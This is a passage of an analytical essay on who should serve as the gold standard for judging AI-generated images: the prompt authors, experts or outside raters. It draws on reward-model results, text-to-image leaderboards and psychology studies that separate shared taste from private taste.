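The random baseline is above 50% because of the half points. A program that always answers "tie" earns a full point on every tied pair and half a point on every other pair. If 68 of the 500 test pairs were ties, it would score exactly 56.8%. The researchers used separate data to tune each model's threshold for declaring a tie. For a scorer with no useful information, the best threshold always produces a tie. That would also explain why the aesthetics predictor scored the same as the random baseline.

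### Whether the experts lacked the author's intent

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman and conclude that real users make a better ground truth than expert annotators. But the gap between 68.0% and 70.5% is small for a test of 500 pairs. Ignoring half points, which would reduce the error slightly, the standard error of the experts' score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times 0.32}{500}}\approx 0.021$$

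or 2.1 points, and PickScore's is about the same. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to +8 points.

The errors are probably not independent, since the experts and the model judged the same pairs and some pairs are hard for anyone. This narrows the interval, but the gap would still exceed sampling error only if the experts and PickScore got different results on fewer than about 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would get different results on about 43%. The researchers report a very small margin for PickScore, but it covers only the variation between three training runs.

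PickScore and the experts both received the prompt and the images without knowing the author's intent, so if the gap between them is real, intent does not explain it. PickScore's advantage would have to come from having learned what this app's users generally like. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and their tastes may have differed from those of people who found the app on Reddit or Discord. PickScore may also have been trained on other choices by the people in the test, because the researchers split the data by prompt and not by user.

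The experts also matched the prompt authors' choices about as often as outsiders match each other's. Their score of 68.0% means they matched about 71% of the authors' clear choices, if 68 of the pairs were ties and the experts never declared one. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the images and instructions were different, but it gives no sign that not knowing the author's intent was a large handicap.

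The comparison between reward models gives the author view better support. PickScore outscored ImageReward, which was trained on contractors' judgments, by 9.4 points, well beyond sampling error. The first HPS, trained on Discord users' choices, scored between the two. However, as Kirstain and colleagues point out, Pick-a-Pic was more than five times larger than the other two datasets, and the models and images also differed.

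A reward model trained on prompt authors' choices still learns an average preference, though it is the average of people who wanted an image. If a hundred people type "an old dog by a window", each with a different dog in mind, the model gets the same prompt a hundred times and can only learn which image they tend to choose. To depict the spaniel that one of them owns, the generator needs more information from that person.

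### A study that could separate intent from taste

An expert can fail to predict a prompt author's choice because the expert doesn't know what the author had in mind or has different taste. The author might also choose differently on another day. To separate these causes, researchers could have each author write a full description of the image they want before seeing any results. The author would then choose between two images, and judge the same pair again some weeks later. Two outsiders would also judge the pair, one after reading the description and the other after reading only the prompt.

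The figures below are invented to illustrate possible results of such a study. Each is the share of pairs on which the later judgment matches the author's original choice.

| Later judge | If intent matters most | If taste matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 85% | 85% |
| Outsider told the intent | 82% | 70% |
| Outsider told nothing | 68% | 68% |

The prompt author's consistency when rating the same images again limits how well anyone else could predict the author's ratings. If outsiders predict those ratings better after reading the author's description of what they wanted, the improvement measures how much the stated intent helps. The remaining disagreement reflects both differences in taste and intentions the author couldn't express. Authors have to write the description before choosing an image, because someone who has already chosen a spaniel may wrongly remember having wanted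 one all along.

The study needs more than 500 pairs. If the two outsiders get different results on 30% of pairs, detecting a five-point difference between them with 80% power takes about 940 pairs. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points, like the one between PickScore and the experts, takes about four times as many.

Nobody seems to have run this study on images. Eldesokey and colleagues came close by giving outsiders knowledge they lacked. They generated images of landmarks, artistic styles and named people or things, and asked annotators yes-or-no questions about them. When annotators could consult reference pictures, they answered "unsure" only 2.5% of the time, and their agreement stabilized with about four annotators. Without the references, it hadn't stabilized with six. So some disagreement between outsiders comes from missing knowledge that researchers can supply. But what a landmark looks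 like is public knowledge, and the researchers compared annotators with each other, not with the prompt author.

Raters who didn't write a prompt still try to work out what its author meant. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examines comments from people who rated the safety of generated images, many of whom judged the prompt's intent as well as the picture. One rater called an image harmless but its prompt definitely harmful. Nobody asked the prompt writers what they meant, so it is unknown whether the raters guessed correctly.

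The most direct comparison of authors with outsiders concerns text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their texts with labels from other people and from language models. Both had significant limitations, though the models did better than the people in nearly every comparison. People did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Similarity gives them no new facts about a particular text, so part of the problem seems to be differences between people. Labeling an emotion is also simpler than choosing between images, which depends on the prompt author's taste as well as their original idea.

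### Telling raters what the image is for

*Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested one part of intent, the purpose of the image. The researchers couldn't observe what each real user wanted, so they assigned purposes to the raters. Nine raters scored images for 1,338 prompts on a four-point scale, judging each image as a t-shirt graphic, a presentation slide or a phone background. The researchers split the raters into three groups of three and rotated the purposes, so each group judged a given prompt's images for only one purpose.

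One image made for the prompt "a hedgehog" shows the kind of difference they found. Its ratings averaged 2 out of 4 as a phone background, 3 for a slide and 3.33 for a t-shirt. Over all prompts, agreement measured by an adapted version of Krippendorff's alpha was as follows:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Phone background, one annotator with the other two | 0.347 |
| Slide, one annotator with the other two | 0.436 |
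| T-shirt, one annotator with the other two | 0.447 |
| T-shirt average with phone average | 0.293 |
| Phone average with slide average | 0.302 |
| Slide average with t-shirt average | 0.458 |

The last figure is higher than the agreement within either slides or t-shirts, but this doesn't show that the purpose hardly matters for them. The figure compares averages of three people, which contain less individual noise than one person's rating. If the purpose made no difference, agreement between those averages should be about 0.6, by a rough calculation that treats alpha as an ordinary correlation. All three results are below that, and the two that involve phone backgrounds are only about half of it.

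So the purpose affects which images people rate highly, and an outsider who doesn't know the purpose is at a disadvantage. But agreement was low even among people who did know it, and lowest for phone backgrounds, which are a personal choice. With only nine annotators, the exact figures could easily change, but they suggest that telling an outsider the author's intent would remove some of the disagreement and leave much of it.

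### Leaderboards with the voters' own prompts

Arena's voters are mostly prompt authors. On its *How It Works* page, Arena asks visitors to type a prompt, compare the results from two anonymous models and decide which best fits their needs. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes users who submit prompts and vote on the resulting images. *K-Sort Arena* (2024), by contrast, describes a site where voters may write a prompt or use a ready-made one, so votes from prompt authors and outsiders can count towards the same ranking.

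Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has visitors judge images for prompts they did not write. Their instructions, given in Hugging Face's post *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*, are to choose the image that best represents the prompt. Both companies turn the votes into Elo-style scores, which work like Bradley–Terry scores in different units. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

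*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives Arena's scores of September 4, 2026. Ten of the generators scored there also appear in a September 29 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The ranks below are among these ten only.

| Generator | Arena score | Arena rank | Artificial Analysis score | Artificial Analysis rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
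| Nano Banana 2 | 1261 | 1 | 1124 | 1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 1258 | 2 | 1079 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1232 | 3 | 1100 | 2 |
| Ideogram 4.0 Quality | 1204 | 4 | 1011 | 7 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 1191 | 5 | 1029 | 4 |
| Grok Imagine Image | 1171 | 6 | 1020 | 6 |
| Cosmos3-Super (agentic) | 1168 | 7 | 993 | 9 |
| FLUX.2 [max] | 1162 | 8 | 1021 | 5 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 1151 | 9 | 944 or 985, depending on host | 10 |
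| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1133 | 10 | 1000 | 8 |

The rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but some differences are larger than the margins of error. Arena's scores imply that Ideogram 4.0 should beat FLUX.2 [max] in 56% of comparisons, while Artificial Analysis' scores imply 49%. The two sites agree more closely at the top. The five leading generators on Artificial Analysis' September list are in the same order in the art category that Arena (2026) published on November 29, except that the last two, which are only two points apart on Arena's list, are swapped.

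The remaining differences cannot safely be attributed to authorship, because the prompts differ too. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, warns that the mix of prompts can bias such rankings. In January 2026, Arena ranked Qwen-Image-2512 thirteenth overall but sixth for portraits, so the subject of the prompts alone can move a generator seven places. Rankings also change over time on the same site. Artificial Analysis ranked Cosmos3-Super fifth in June and 48th by late September. New generators explain part of that fall, but GPT Image 2's lead over Cosmos3-Super also grew from 109 points to 178.

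A study with prompts more like Arena's matched its ranking more closely. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper by the developers of an open generator, used 1,200 prompts that a model wrote in the manner of 27 kinds of user, from novices to professionals. Annotators cast more than 4,000 blind votes on nine generators. The scores correlated with Arena's at 0.986 and put the generators in the same order. This was a developer's test of a few generators, but it suggests that people who didn't write the prompts can reproduce a ranking made by prompt authors if the prompts are similar.

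Intent can still matter a great deal for individual images. The spaniel's owner has a strong reason to prefer one picture, but there is no reason to expect private ideas like this to favour the same generator over thousands of prompts, so they mostly cancel out in a leaderboard. A developer choosing between generators can therefore rely on outsiders, even if outsiders often choose the wrong image for a particular author.

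### Unchecked users, repeated prompts and outside audiences

Wu and colleagues object that it is difficult to control quality or study bias when the raters are anonymous internet users. They could describe their own annotators' age, education and employment, whereas Pick-a-Pic's users are largely unknown. Kirstain and colleagues, who built Pick-a-Pic, required a Gmail or Discord login and banned users who chose images implausibly fast, but they accept that some may still have been careless.

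An author's judgments are also harder in principle to check than a contractor's. The usual screening removes contractors who disagree with everyone else, because they may be making mistakes. If the author is the gold standard, disagreement with other people doesn't show that the author is wrong, since the author may know something they don't. A developer can still check whether authors make the same choice twice, but Pick-a-Pic's app made this difficult by replacing an image as soon as the user rejected it.

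Wu and colleagues also found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples come from prompts that occur more than 50 times, which make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. By these figures, each such prompt supplied about 115 examples on average. The app encourages this repetition because a user can keep replacing the losing image indefinitely. In training, Kirstain and colleagues gave each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred, and their test set has only one example per prompt, each from a different user. So the repetition probably did little harm to PickScore or its test.

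Prompt authors can also overlook what they asked for. Ban and colleagues collected 310 demanding Arena prompts, averaging about 430 words, and had a model check roughly 30 requirements for each. Recraft V4 came fourth of eleven generators on this test, although it was 29th on Arena. Perhaps the voters cared more about beauty than about their own instructions, in which case their votes express what they wanted. But perhaps few of them checked 30 details before voting, in which case their votes don't.

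The case for the prompt author as gold standard is weakest when the image is for other people. Arena's categories include logos, packaging and advertisements, whose success depends on customers. A designer who writes the prompt for a poster knows what the client asked for and can reject an image that gets it wrong. But because the designer already knows the poster's intended message, they may not notice that a passer-by can't understand it. Someone who has never seen the prompt is a better judge of whether the message is clear.

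## The view that each viewer has a standard of their own

On this view, each viewer judges images by their own standard, so two people can disagree about an image without either being wrong. For example, one person may enjoy the strong color in a poster while another finds it loud. The average of viewers' judgments may match nobody's own judgment. A generator succeeds when each person likes the images it makes for them.

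A personal standard has to apply to more than one prompt. The person who typed "an old dog by a window" wanted a spaniel in that picture, but a preference for muted color or low evening light would affect every picture they ask for. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, argue that users don't state all such preferences, so two people who type the same prompt may want quite different pictures.

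The view also holds only if these differences last. If someone prefers the vivid picture on Monday and the muted one on Friday for no particular reason, they have no standard for a model to learn, and averaging is the right remedy. Researchers can test whether preferences last by showing the same people the same pictures twice.

### How repeated ratings separate taste from error

Psychologists have studied shared and private taste using photographs of faces. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) defines shared taste as the standards that make two judges agree to some extent, and private taste as the standards that make one judge disagree with the others in a repeatable way. He argued that most researchers at the time, who believed that people largely share their taste in faces, had misread their main statistic.

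That statistic was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the average ratings from one group of judges would match those from another group of the same size. (Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters, is a different statistic.) For $n$ judges whose ratings correlate with each other at $r$ on average,

$$\alpha=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the ratings of eighty judges correlate with one another at only 0.10, alpha is still 0.90, so their averages are reliable even though the judges hardly agree. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar result for real ratings of photographs, where the averages from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976 but the ratings of two individual participants correlated at only about 0.40. A leaderboard with thousands of votes can likewise have very precise scores even if its voters don't have similar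 taste.

Weak correlations between people's ratings don't prove that each person has their own standard. Suppose two judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, and each judge's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with their own earlier ratings. Then everything stable in their judgments is shared, and the remaining variation is error.

Hönekopp therefore had 31 judges rate 77 portraits from 1 to 7, and had them rate the same portraits again a week later. Imagine a portrait that averages 5. A judge who gives it 2 both times, while rating the other portraits much as everyone else does, is showing private taste. If the judge gives it 2 and then 5, at least part of the first answer was error. Applied to all the ratings, this reasoning splits their variance as follows:

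| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Some faces appeal more to everyone (shared taste) | 0.72 | 34% |
| A judge repeatedly likes certain faces more or less than others do (private taste) | 0.69 | 33% |
| Some judges give higher ratings to every face | 0.27 | 13% |
| A judge is more generous in one session than in the other | 0.05 | 2% |
| Error | 0.39 | 18% |

The private share of stable taste is then

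$$\frac{0.69}{0.69+0.72}\approx 0.49$$

If a rater's general generosity also counts as taste, the share rises to (0.69 + 0.27) / (0.69 + 0.27 + 0.72), or about 0.57. The share without generosity is the relevant one for pairwise comparisons, because a generous rater scores both images higher.

Two more experiments gave private shares of 0.56 and 0.44. In all three, as the personal view predicts, judges' ratings correlated much more strongly with their own ratings from a week earlier (0.72 to 0.74 on average) than with each other's (0.31 to 0.43).

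These correlations can be turned into choices between two pictures. If ratings follow a bell curve and ties are ignored, two sets of ratings that correlate at $r$ favor the same picture with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With the first experiment's correlations of 0.40 between judges and 0.74 on retest, a judge's choice between two faces could be predicted this well:

| What predicts the judge's choice | Correlation | Correct predictions |
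|---|---|---|
| Another judge's ratings | 0.40 | 63% |
| The average of a very large group | 0.63 | 72% |
| The judge's own ratings a week earlier | 0.74 | 77% |
| The judge's own standard, known without error | 0.86 | 83% |

The second and fourth correlations are the square roots of 0.40 and 0.74, since averaging removes the error from one side of the comparison. By this estimate, a perfect model of the average judge would be right 72% of the time, and a perfect model of a single judge would be right 83% of the time. Personalization could therefore raise accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points, at least for faces like these.

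The private share depends heavily on which pictures people compare. When Hönekopp reanalyzed only the middle half of the faces in each experiment, which had similar average ratings, the private share averaged 0.84. For the most and least attractive quarters together, it was 0.35. Private variance was almost the same in both sets (0.64 and 0.68), but shared variance rose from 0.13 to 1.26 because people agree about the difference between a very attractive face and a very unattractive one.

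If the same is true of generated images, private taste should matter more as generators improve. When most pictures are competent, fewer are plainly worse, so raters have less to agree about. In HPD v2, raters comparing two equally good generators had low agreement, which fits this account, but without repeated ratings, error could also explain it.

### Landscapes, buildings and artworks

In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed more in their taste for pictures of faces and natural landscapes than for pictures of building exteriors, interiors and artworks. In a second experiment, the same people rated both landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about the landscapes. Their ratings of the two were equally reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Vessel and colleagues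 suggest that faces and landscapes matter to most people in similar ways, whereas people draw on more varied experience to judge buildings and art.

*Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites figures from earlier work on still pictures. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Squaring the figure for artworks gives a correlation of roughly 0.1 between two individuals. By the formula above, they would choose the same one of two artworks about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure for faces is well above the 0.63 implied by Hönekopp's first experiment, perhaps because these faces varied more, so the correlations depend on the particular set of pictures as well as the kind of picture.

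A much larger sample shows a similar pattern. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalyzed ratings by more than 1,500 Australian twins, who had seen some of the pictures twice. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 69% of all variance in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These figures include differences in how generously people rate overall, and the researchers had excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. Such people contribute mostly error, so stable differences would probably make up less of the variance in an unfiltered sample.

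Relatives also had more similar taste than strangers. Across the three kinds of pictures, ratings correlated at 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Passing moods and slips can't be the only reasons people disagree, because then family ties would make no difference. The effect is small, though, and even identical twins differed a good deal.

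How long a person's taste lasts is less certain. Hönekopp's judges waited a week between sessions, and many studies repeat pictures within a single sitting. These results rule out momentary slips as the main cause of disagreement, but they can't show that someone who likes muted color this year will still like it in five years.

### Taste that depends on a person's own life

A stable preference can still be hard to predict. Someone may like a picture because it resembles the street they grew up on, and a model cannot predict that from their favorite colors alone.

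In the first study in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues, 2023), 33 people rated how much 148 artworks moved them, and then how much each one related to their own experiences and identity. Works that people found more relevant to themselves also appealed to them more, and an online study with 208 people gave the same result. But each person gave both ratings, so liking a picture could have led them to see it as more relevant to themselves.

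The researchers then created personally relevant pictures themselves. They asked people about their memories, interests and background, chose photographs to match, and used a neural network to repaint them in the styles of existing artworks. Each of 45 participants rated pictures made for them, pictures made for somebody else, and real artworks. People found the pictures made for them more appealing than the matched controls, and about as appealing as the human-made art. An outside rater who judged only the style and execution of these pictures would have missed part of what made them appealing to the person they were made for.

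Vessel and colleagues also note that shared taste limits what any model can predict from the picture alone. According to earlier studies, shared taste accounts for only 10% to 20% of the reliable variance in ratings of artworks. Models that use only the picture's features already explain roughly 16% to 20% of the variance in such ratings, so they have little room to improve. A reward model that gives a picture one score for everyone faces the same limit, and it needs information about the viewer to predict ratings of art more accurately.

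A generator could learn a viewer's private taste from a few dozen ratings if that taste consists mostly of recurring preferences, such as warm light or empty compositions. If it depends mostly on personal associations, the generator could learn a great deal about the viewer's taste in style and still often fail to predict which picture they will like.

### PAMELA's test on generated images

Maerten and colleagues collected ratings to find out how much of a person's taste in generated images a model can learn. Their dataset, PAMELA, has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, of which 1,977 are art and 3,100 are photographic, including fashion, food, architecture and film-like scenes. To limit visible errors, the researchers used two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people took part, and each image got ratings from 15 of them on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". The researchers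 asked participants to consider how beautiful the image was and how much they liked it and felt drawn to it.

The researchers then trained a model to predict each person's rating. Its inputs are the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, and facts about the viewer such as age and gender. For each person in the training data, it also learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about their ratings.

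A new user has no embedding, so the model estimates one from 15 images that the user has rated. It averages numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to the ones the user rated highly, and finds the five training users whose averages are most similar. The new user's embedding is then a weighted average of theirs:

$$\hat e_u=\sum_{n=1}^{5} w_n e_n$$

where more similar users get larger weights $w_n$. Music and film services have long made recommendations in much the same way.

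The researchers tested the model on 27 people whose ratings were not used to train it. Given two images that one of these people had rated, it picked the image that person rated higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, which makes the same prediction for every viewer, did so 64.3% of the time, and ImageReward 59.8%.

The two-point lead over HPSv3 is less certain than it looks, because 66.3% was the best of eleven reported results, each for a different combination of the number of rated images and the number of similar users. The average was 65.0%, the lowest was 63.7%, and three of the eleven were below HPSv3. PAMELA's model had also trained on ratings of images from the same two generators, given on the same slider, and HPSv3 had not, so some of the lead could have nothing to do with personal taste.

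A fairer test is to retrain the model without user embeddings and see what changes. Maerten and colleagues did this and averaged the results over PAMELA and two datasets of ratings of artworks and photographs:

| Version of the model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without user embeddings | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Without facts such as age and gender | 73.8% | 70.3% |

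Embeddings based on hundreds of ratings per person improved predictions for known users by about two points. For new users, embeddings estimated from 15 ratings and a few similar people made predictions worse by more than one point. Perhaps 15 ratings are too few, or perhaps people who agree about those 15 images often disagree about others.

### Pairs on which viewers contradict each other

Overall accuracy can hide how well a model predicts personal taste, because many pairs contain one image that nearly everyone prefers. Maerten and colleagues therefore also looked at pairs where one user preferred image A and another preferred image B. A model that predicts the same choice for both users is right about one and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on these pairs.

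On images it hadn't seen before, PAMELA's model scored 61.4% on these pairs for known users and 55.2% for new users. A model can't predict random errors, so the result for known users is good evidence that their disagreements follow a lasting pattern. A tendency to give high or low ratings overall can't explain the result either, because each prediction compares two ratings by the same person.

The pattern the model found is weak, however. A score of 61.4% is what it would get by knowing the answer on 23% of the pairs and guessing on the rest. For new users, the equivalent is 10%. (The researchers don't report how a general model did on these pairs. If some of them had a clear majority on one side, it could have scored above 50% by siding with that majority.)

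Many of the contradictions may involve people who only slightly prefer one image to the other. On a continuous slider, someone might give one image 61 and another 62, and the test counts this as a preference. The model's accuracy rose steadily as the researchers dropped pairs with close ratings, reaching almost 80% when the two ratings had to differ by about one step, such as from "fair" to "good".

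Maerten and colleagues conclude that PAMELA does well when people have clear preferences. That seems right, but clear preferences aren't necessarily personal. A person who rates two images far apart may be comparing a good image with a poor one, and most other viewers would agree. HPSv3 also improved when the close pairs were removed, and PAMELA's lead over it grew only slightly. Much of the improvement must therefore come from preferences that people share.

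The PAMELA results suggest some stable personal taste and a lot of near-indifference, but they don't show how much of each there is. Maerten and colleagues report no repeated ratings, so when the model mispredicts someone's rating, nobody can tell whether the model's estimate of their taste was wrong or they moved the slider carelessly. A fairly small follow-up would fill this gap. If 200 people each rated 50 images again a few weeks later, the 10,000 new ratings would add about 14% to the dataset and allow the same calculation that Hönekopp made for faces. Nobody seems to have published that calculation for generated images.

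### Other models of one person's taste

A second system found a much larger benefit. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, describe PAT, which assumes that everyone judges images on the same set of qualities but cares about them to different degrees. The researchers started from 512 visual attributes, covering things like art style, palette, composition and mood, and compressed them into 50 scores per image. PAT then learns a weight for each score from the user's past choices. User $u$'s reward for an image with scores $s$ is

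$$r_u=(G+b_u)\cdot s$$

where $G$ holds the weights that users share and $b_u$ holds this user's departures from them. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted choice.

Suppose images are scored only on saturation and soft light, and image A scores one point higher than image B on saturation but one point lower on soft light. If all viewers share weights of 0.5 for saturation and 0.4 for soft light, A leads by 0.1 and should win 52% of the time. If the soft-light weight stays the same but a user cares more about saturation and gives it a weight of 1.1, A leads by 0.7 and should win 67% of the time. For a user who dislikes saturation and gives it a weight of −0.3, A trails by 0.7 and should win 33% of the time.

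Bai and colleagues tested PAT on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, holding out 50 choices from each. PAT predicted 77.1% of these choices, compared with 69.5% when all users had the same weights. The gain was at least 5.5 points even for the group of users with only 11 to 20 past choices. The test covered more than 30,000 choices, so sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

Some of the gap may come from what users wanted for a particular prompt, though, rather than from their general taste. Pick-a-Pic's users often made many choices for one of their own prompts, and Bai and colleagues describe holding out individual choices, not whole prompts. Suppose a user made twenty choices while looking for a dark, moody castle. If fifteen of them were in the training data, PAT could learn that this user likes dark images and predict the other five correctly, even if the user normally prefers bright ones.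 Holding out all of a user's choices for certain prompts would show how much of the 7.6 points carries over to new ideas. PAMELA's participants rated images for prompts they hadn't written, so its smaller gain is less likely to include this effect.

PAT's effect on generated images is also uncertain. When Bai and colleagues used PAT to steer a generator, GPT-5.5 judged that the steered image suited the user better in 63.0% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 had built a profile of each user from ten of their recorded choices, but the users never saw the images.

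*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduces PIGReward, a model that first writes an explanation for each of a user's past choices. From these explanations it works out what the user seems to care about, then scores new images on those points. A user could read the reasons and correct them, which is impossible with a list of 50 weights. However, a fluent explanation may not be the real reason for a choice.

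They also built a test, PIGBench, from the rankings of 75 people. Each set has four images that interpret a simple prompt in different ways, and the researchers removed sets that seemed unlikely to divide people. Seven general scorers got between 36% and 52% on it. These low scores show that general scorers fail where people differ, but the selection makes such cases more common in the test than in ordinary use. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only about a hundred comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little.

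The same paper reports only 51.0% or 54.3% for PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, depending on how ties count, whereas Kirstain and colleagues reported 70.5% on their own test. The general models seem to have been at a disadvantage in this setup, so beating them doesn't show how much personalization adds.

Companies already personalize image generators, although these questions remain unsettled. Midjourney, a popular image generator, turned personalization on by default with version 7 in April 2025. Users choose between pairs of images, and the generator adapts its style to their choices. A fair way to test such a profile is to show people unlabeled images made with their own profile and with a stranger's. Maerten and colleagues did a similar study, in which users somewhat preferred the images optimized for them.

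### Age, country and training in art

There is little evidence of large group differences in taste. If people's tastes did differ mainly by group, a developer could tune one generator for each group without learning about individuals.

The most specific claim is about age. Maerten and colleagues averaged the embeddings of PAMELA's users in each age range and used the model to steer a generator towards images each range was predicted to like. Images steered for younger users had more saturated colors. They conclude from this that the saturated look favored by general reward models reflects the taste of the groups who supplied most of the labels.

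But this describes how the model behaves, and it may exaggerate a weak tendency in the ratings, since the steering searches for whatever raises the predicted score. A direct test would measure the saturation of PAMELA's images and check whether younger people rated the saturated ones higher. Most of HPD v2's annotators were under 35, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't confirm it. Facts such as people's age and gender also added little to the researchers' own model, whose accuracy for new users fell by only 0.3 points without them.

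Studies that compare countries are harder to find than studies that collect votes from many countries. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) collected over two million votes on four generators from 144,292 people in 145 countries. They report the voters' continents, ages and genders, and argue that this variety reduces bias. But they give only one ranking for all voters, so readers can't tell whether voters in Africa and Europe preferred the same generator. Even if a sample represents the world's population well, its average can suit some regions better than others.

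Hönekopp's second experiment gives a rough idea of how much background matters, at least for faces. The faces and judges were Asian, Black and Caucasian, and none of the Asian or Black judges had been born in Germany, where the study took place. Judges rated faces of their own group slightly higher, at 3.5 on average against 3.3 for the others. Yet the private share of taste was only seven points higher than in the first experiment, where everyone was Caucasian, so most of the private taste was already present among people with similar backgrounds.

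Training in art doesn't seem to bring people's perceptions together, either. *Warm, lively, rough?* had people rate the effects of artworks. Participants agreed fairly consistently on whether a work seemed warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light, but much less on most other scales. People with more knowledge of art agreed no more than people with less. The ratings didn't measure how much people enjoyed the works, so experts could still share preferences. But a developer shouldn't assume that hiring artists will remove differences in taste. The professional artists who helped to build HPSv3 agreed on 80% of pairs, but without laypeople's judgments of the same pairs, we can't tell whether their training was the reason.

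People's tastes may differ less by group than by how unusual they are. In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that tastes vary mainly in how close they are to the average. People with unusual taste in images also tended to have unusual taste in sounds. Bignardi and colleagues found something similar in the twins, although typicality and generosity together explained less than half of the variance in ratings.

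If this holds for generated images, an average reward model works reasonably well for most people but badly for a scattered minority. The people in that minority would be hard to notice because they don't share a common complaint. Screening raters for agreement also tends to keep the minority's preferences out of the training data.

### Using a personal standard as the gold judgment

A developer who accepts the personal view can still compare two generators by having each make images for many users and counting how many users prefer each one's results. This averages people's satisfaction rather than their taste. If one person gets a vivid picture, another gets a muted one, and both are pleased, both pictures count in the generator's favor. A reward model based on average taste would give one of them a lower score.

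Using a separate standard for each viewer only works when each viewer can have their own image. Everyone who passes a poster sees the same image, so its designer has to weigh their preferences against each other and faces the problems of averaging again.

Even for personal images, a developer has to start from the average taste, because the best guess about a new user is that they like what people in general like. PAT's formula reflects this by keeping $b_u$ close to zero until the user's choices provide evidence for something else. The developer therefore needs a good model of the average taste and has to decide how quickly to move away from it. Moving too quickly makes predictions worse, as PAMELA's results for new users show.

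The user's own answers are also less reliable than the word "gold" suggests. If people are as consistent about generated images as Hönekopp's judges were about faces, rating two images once each identifies the one a person really prefers about 83% of the time. Averaging three ratings made on different days would raise this to about 90%. Few users would rate every picture three times, but a small group of paid testers could, and their answers would show how well a personal reward model predicts what people consistently like.

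## The view that only some criteria have a right answer

On this view, a gold standard exists for questions of fact, such as whether a hand has six fingers, but not for beauty. If a prompt asks for a cat and the image has none, a rater who says the cat is there has made a mistake, but nobody can prove to a viewer that they are wrong to prefer a muted picture. A developer can check a generator against the facts, but should treat votes about beauty as a record of what particular people like.

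The main attraction of this view is that when a criterion has a right answer, it doesn't matter who judges it. A contractor, the prompt's author and a stranger should all count the same number of fingers, and if one of them doesn't, the others can ask them to count again. Screening raters for agreement is also easier to defend when they are counting fingers, because it mostly removes people who miscount, whereas screening them on judgments of beauty removes people with unusual taste.

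If the view is right, raters should agree more about facts than about beauty, and researchers can check this by measuring agreement on each criterion. But agreement is only an indirect sign of a right answer. Nearly everyone may find a sunset prettier than a car park without that being a fact, and people can disagree about a fact that is hard to see.

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, tested human judgment of a fact of this kind. They rendered human bodies from a 3D model, half with normal joint angles and half with abnormal ones, so they knew the right answer for every picture. Their human evaluator judged 78.2% of the bodies correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The evaluator was right 99% of the time about whether two objects were positioned as the prompt described, such as one above the other.

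Suppose two people are each right about the bodies 78.2% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.782^2+0.218^2\approx 0.66$$

ImageReward's annotators agreed about which image they preferred at nearly the same rate, 65.3%. An agreement rate of about 66% could therefore come from either a hard factual question or a matter of taste.

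A more revealing test is whether pointing out evidence gives a rater a reason to change their answer. It does for a rater who missed a sixth finger, but a rater who likes saturated color learns nothing new from being told that a picture is saturated. The reference pictures in Eldesokey and colleagues' study provided the first kind of evidence and helped annotators agree.

### Agreement about the match with the prompt

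In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that forbid something, such as "a non-wooden bench". They had 36 annotators label 600 images, with three annotators per image. The annotators answered a yes-or-no question about each object, property and relation in the prompt, such as whether there was a bench and whether it was wooden. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, and all three annotators gave the same answer to 84.9% of the questions.

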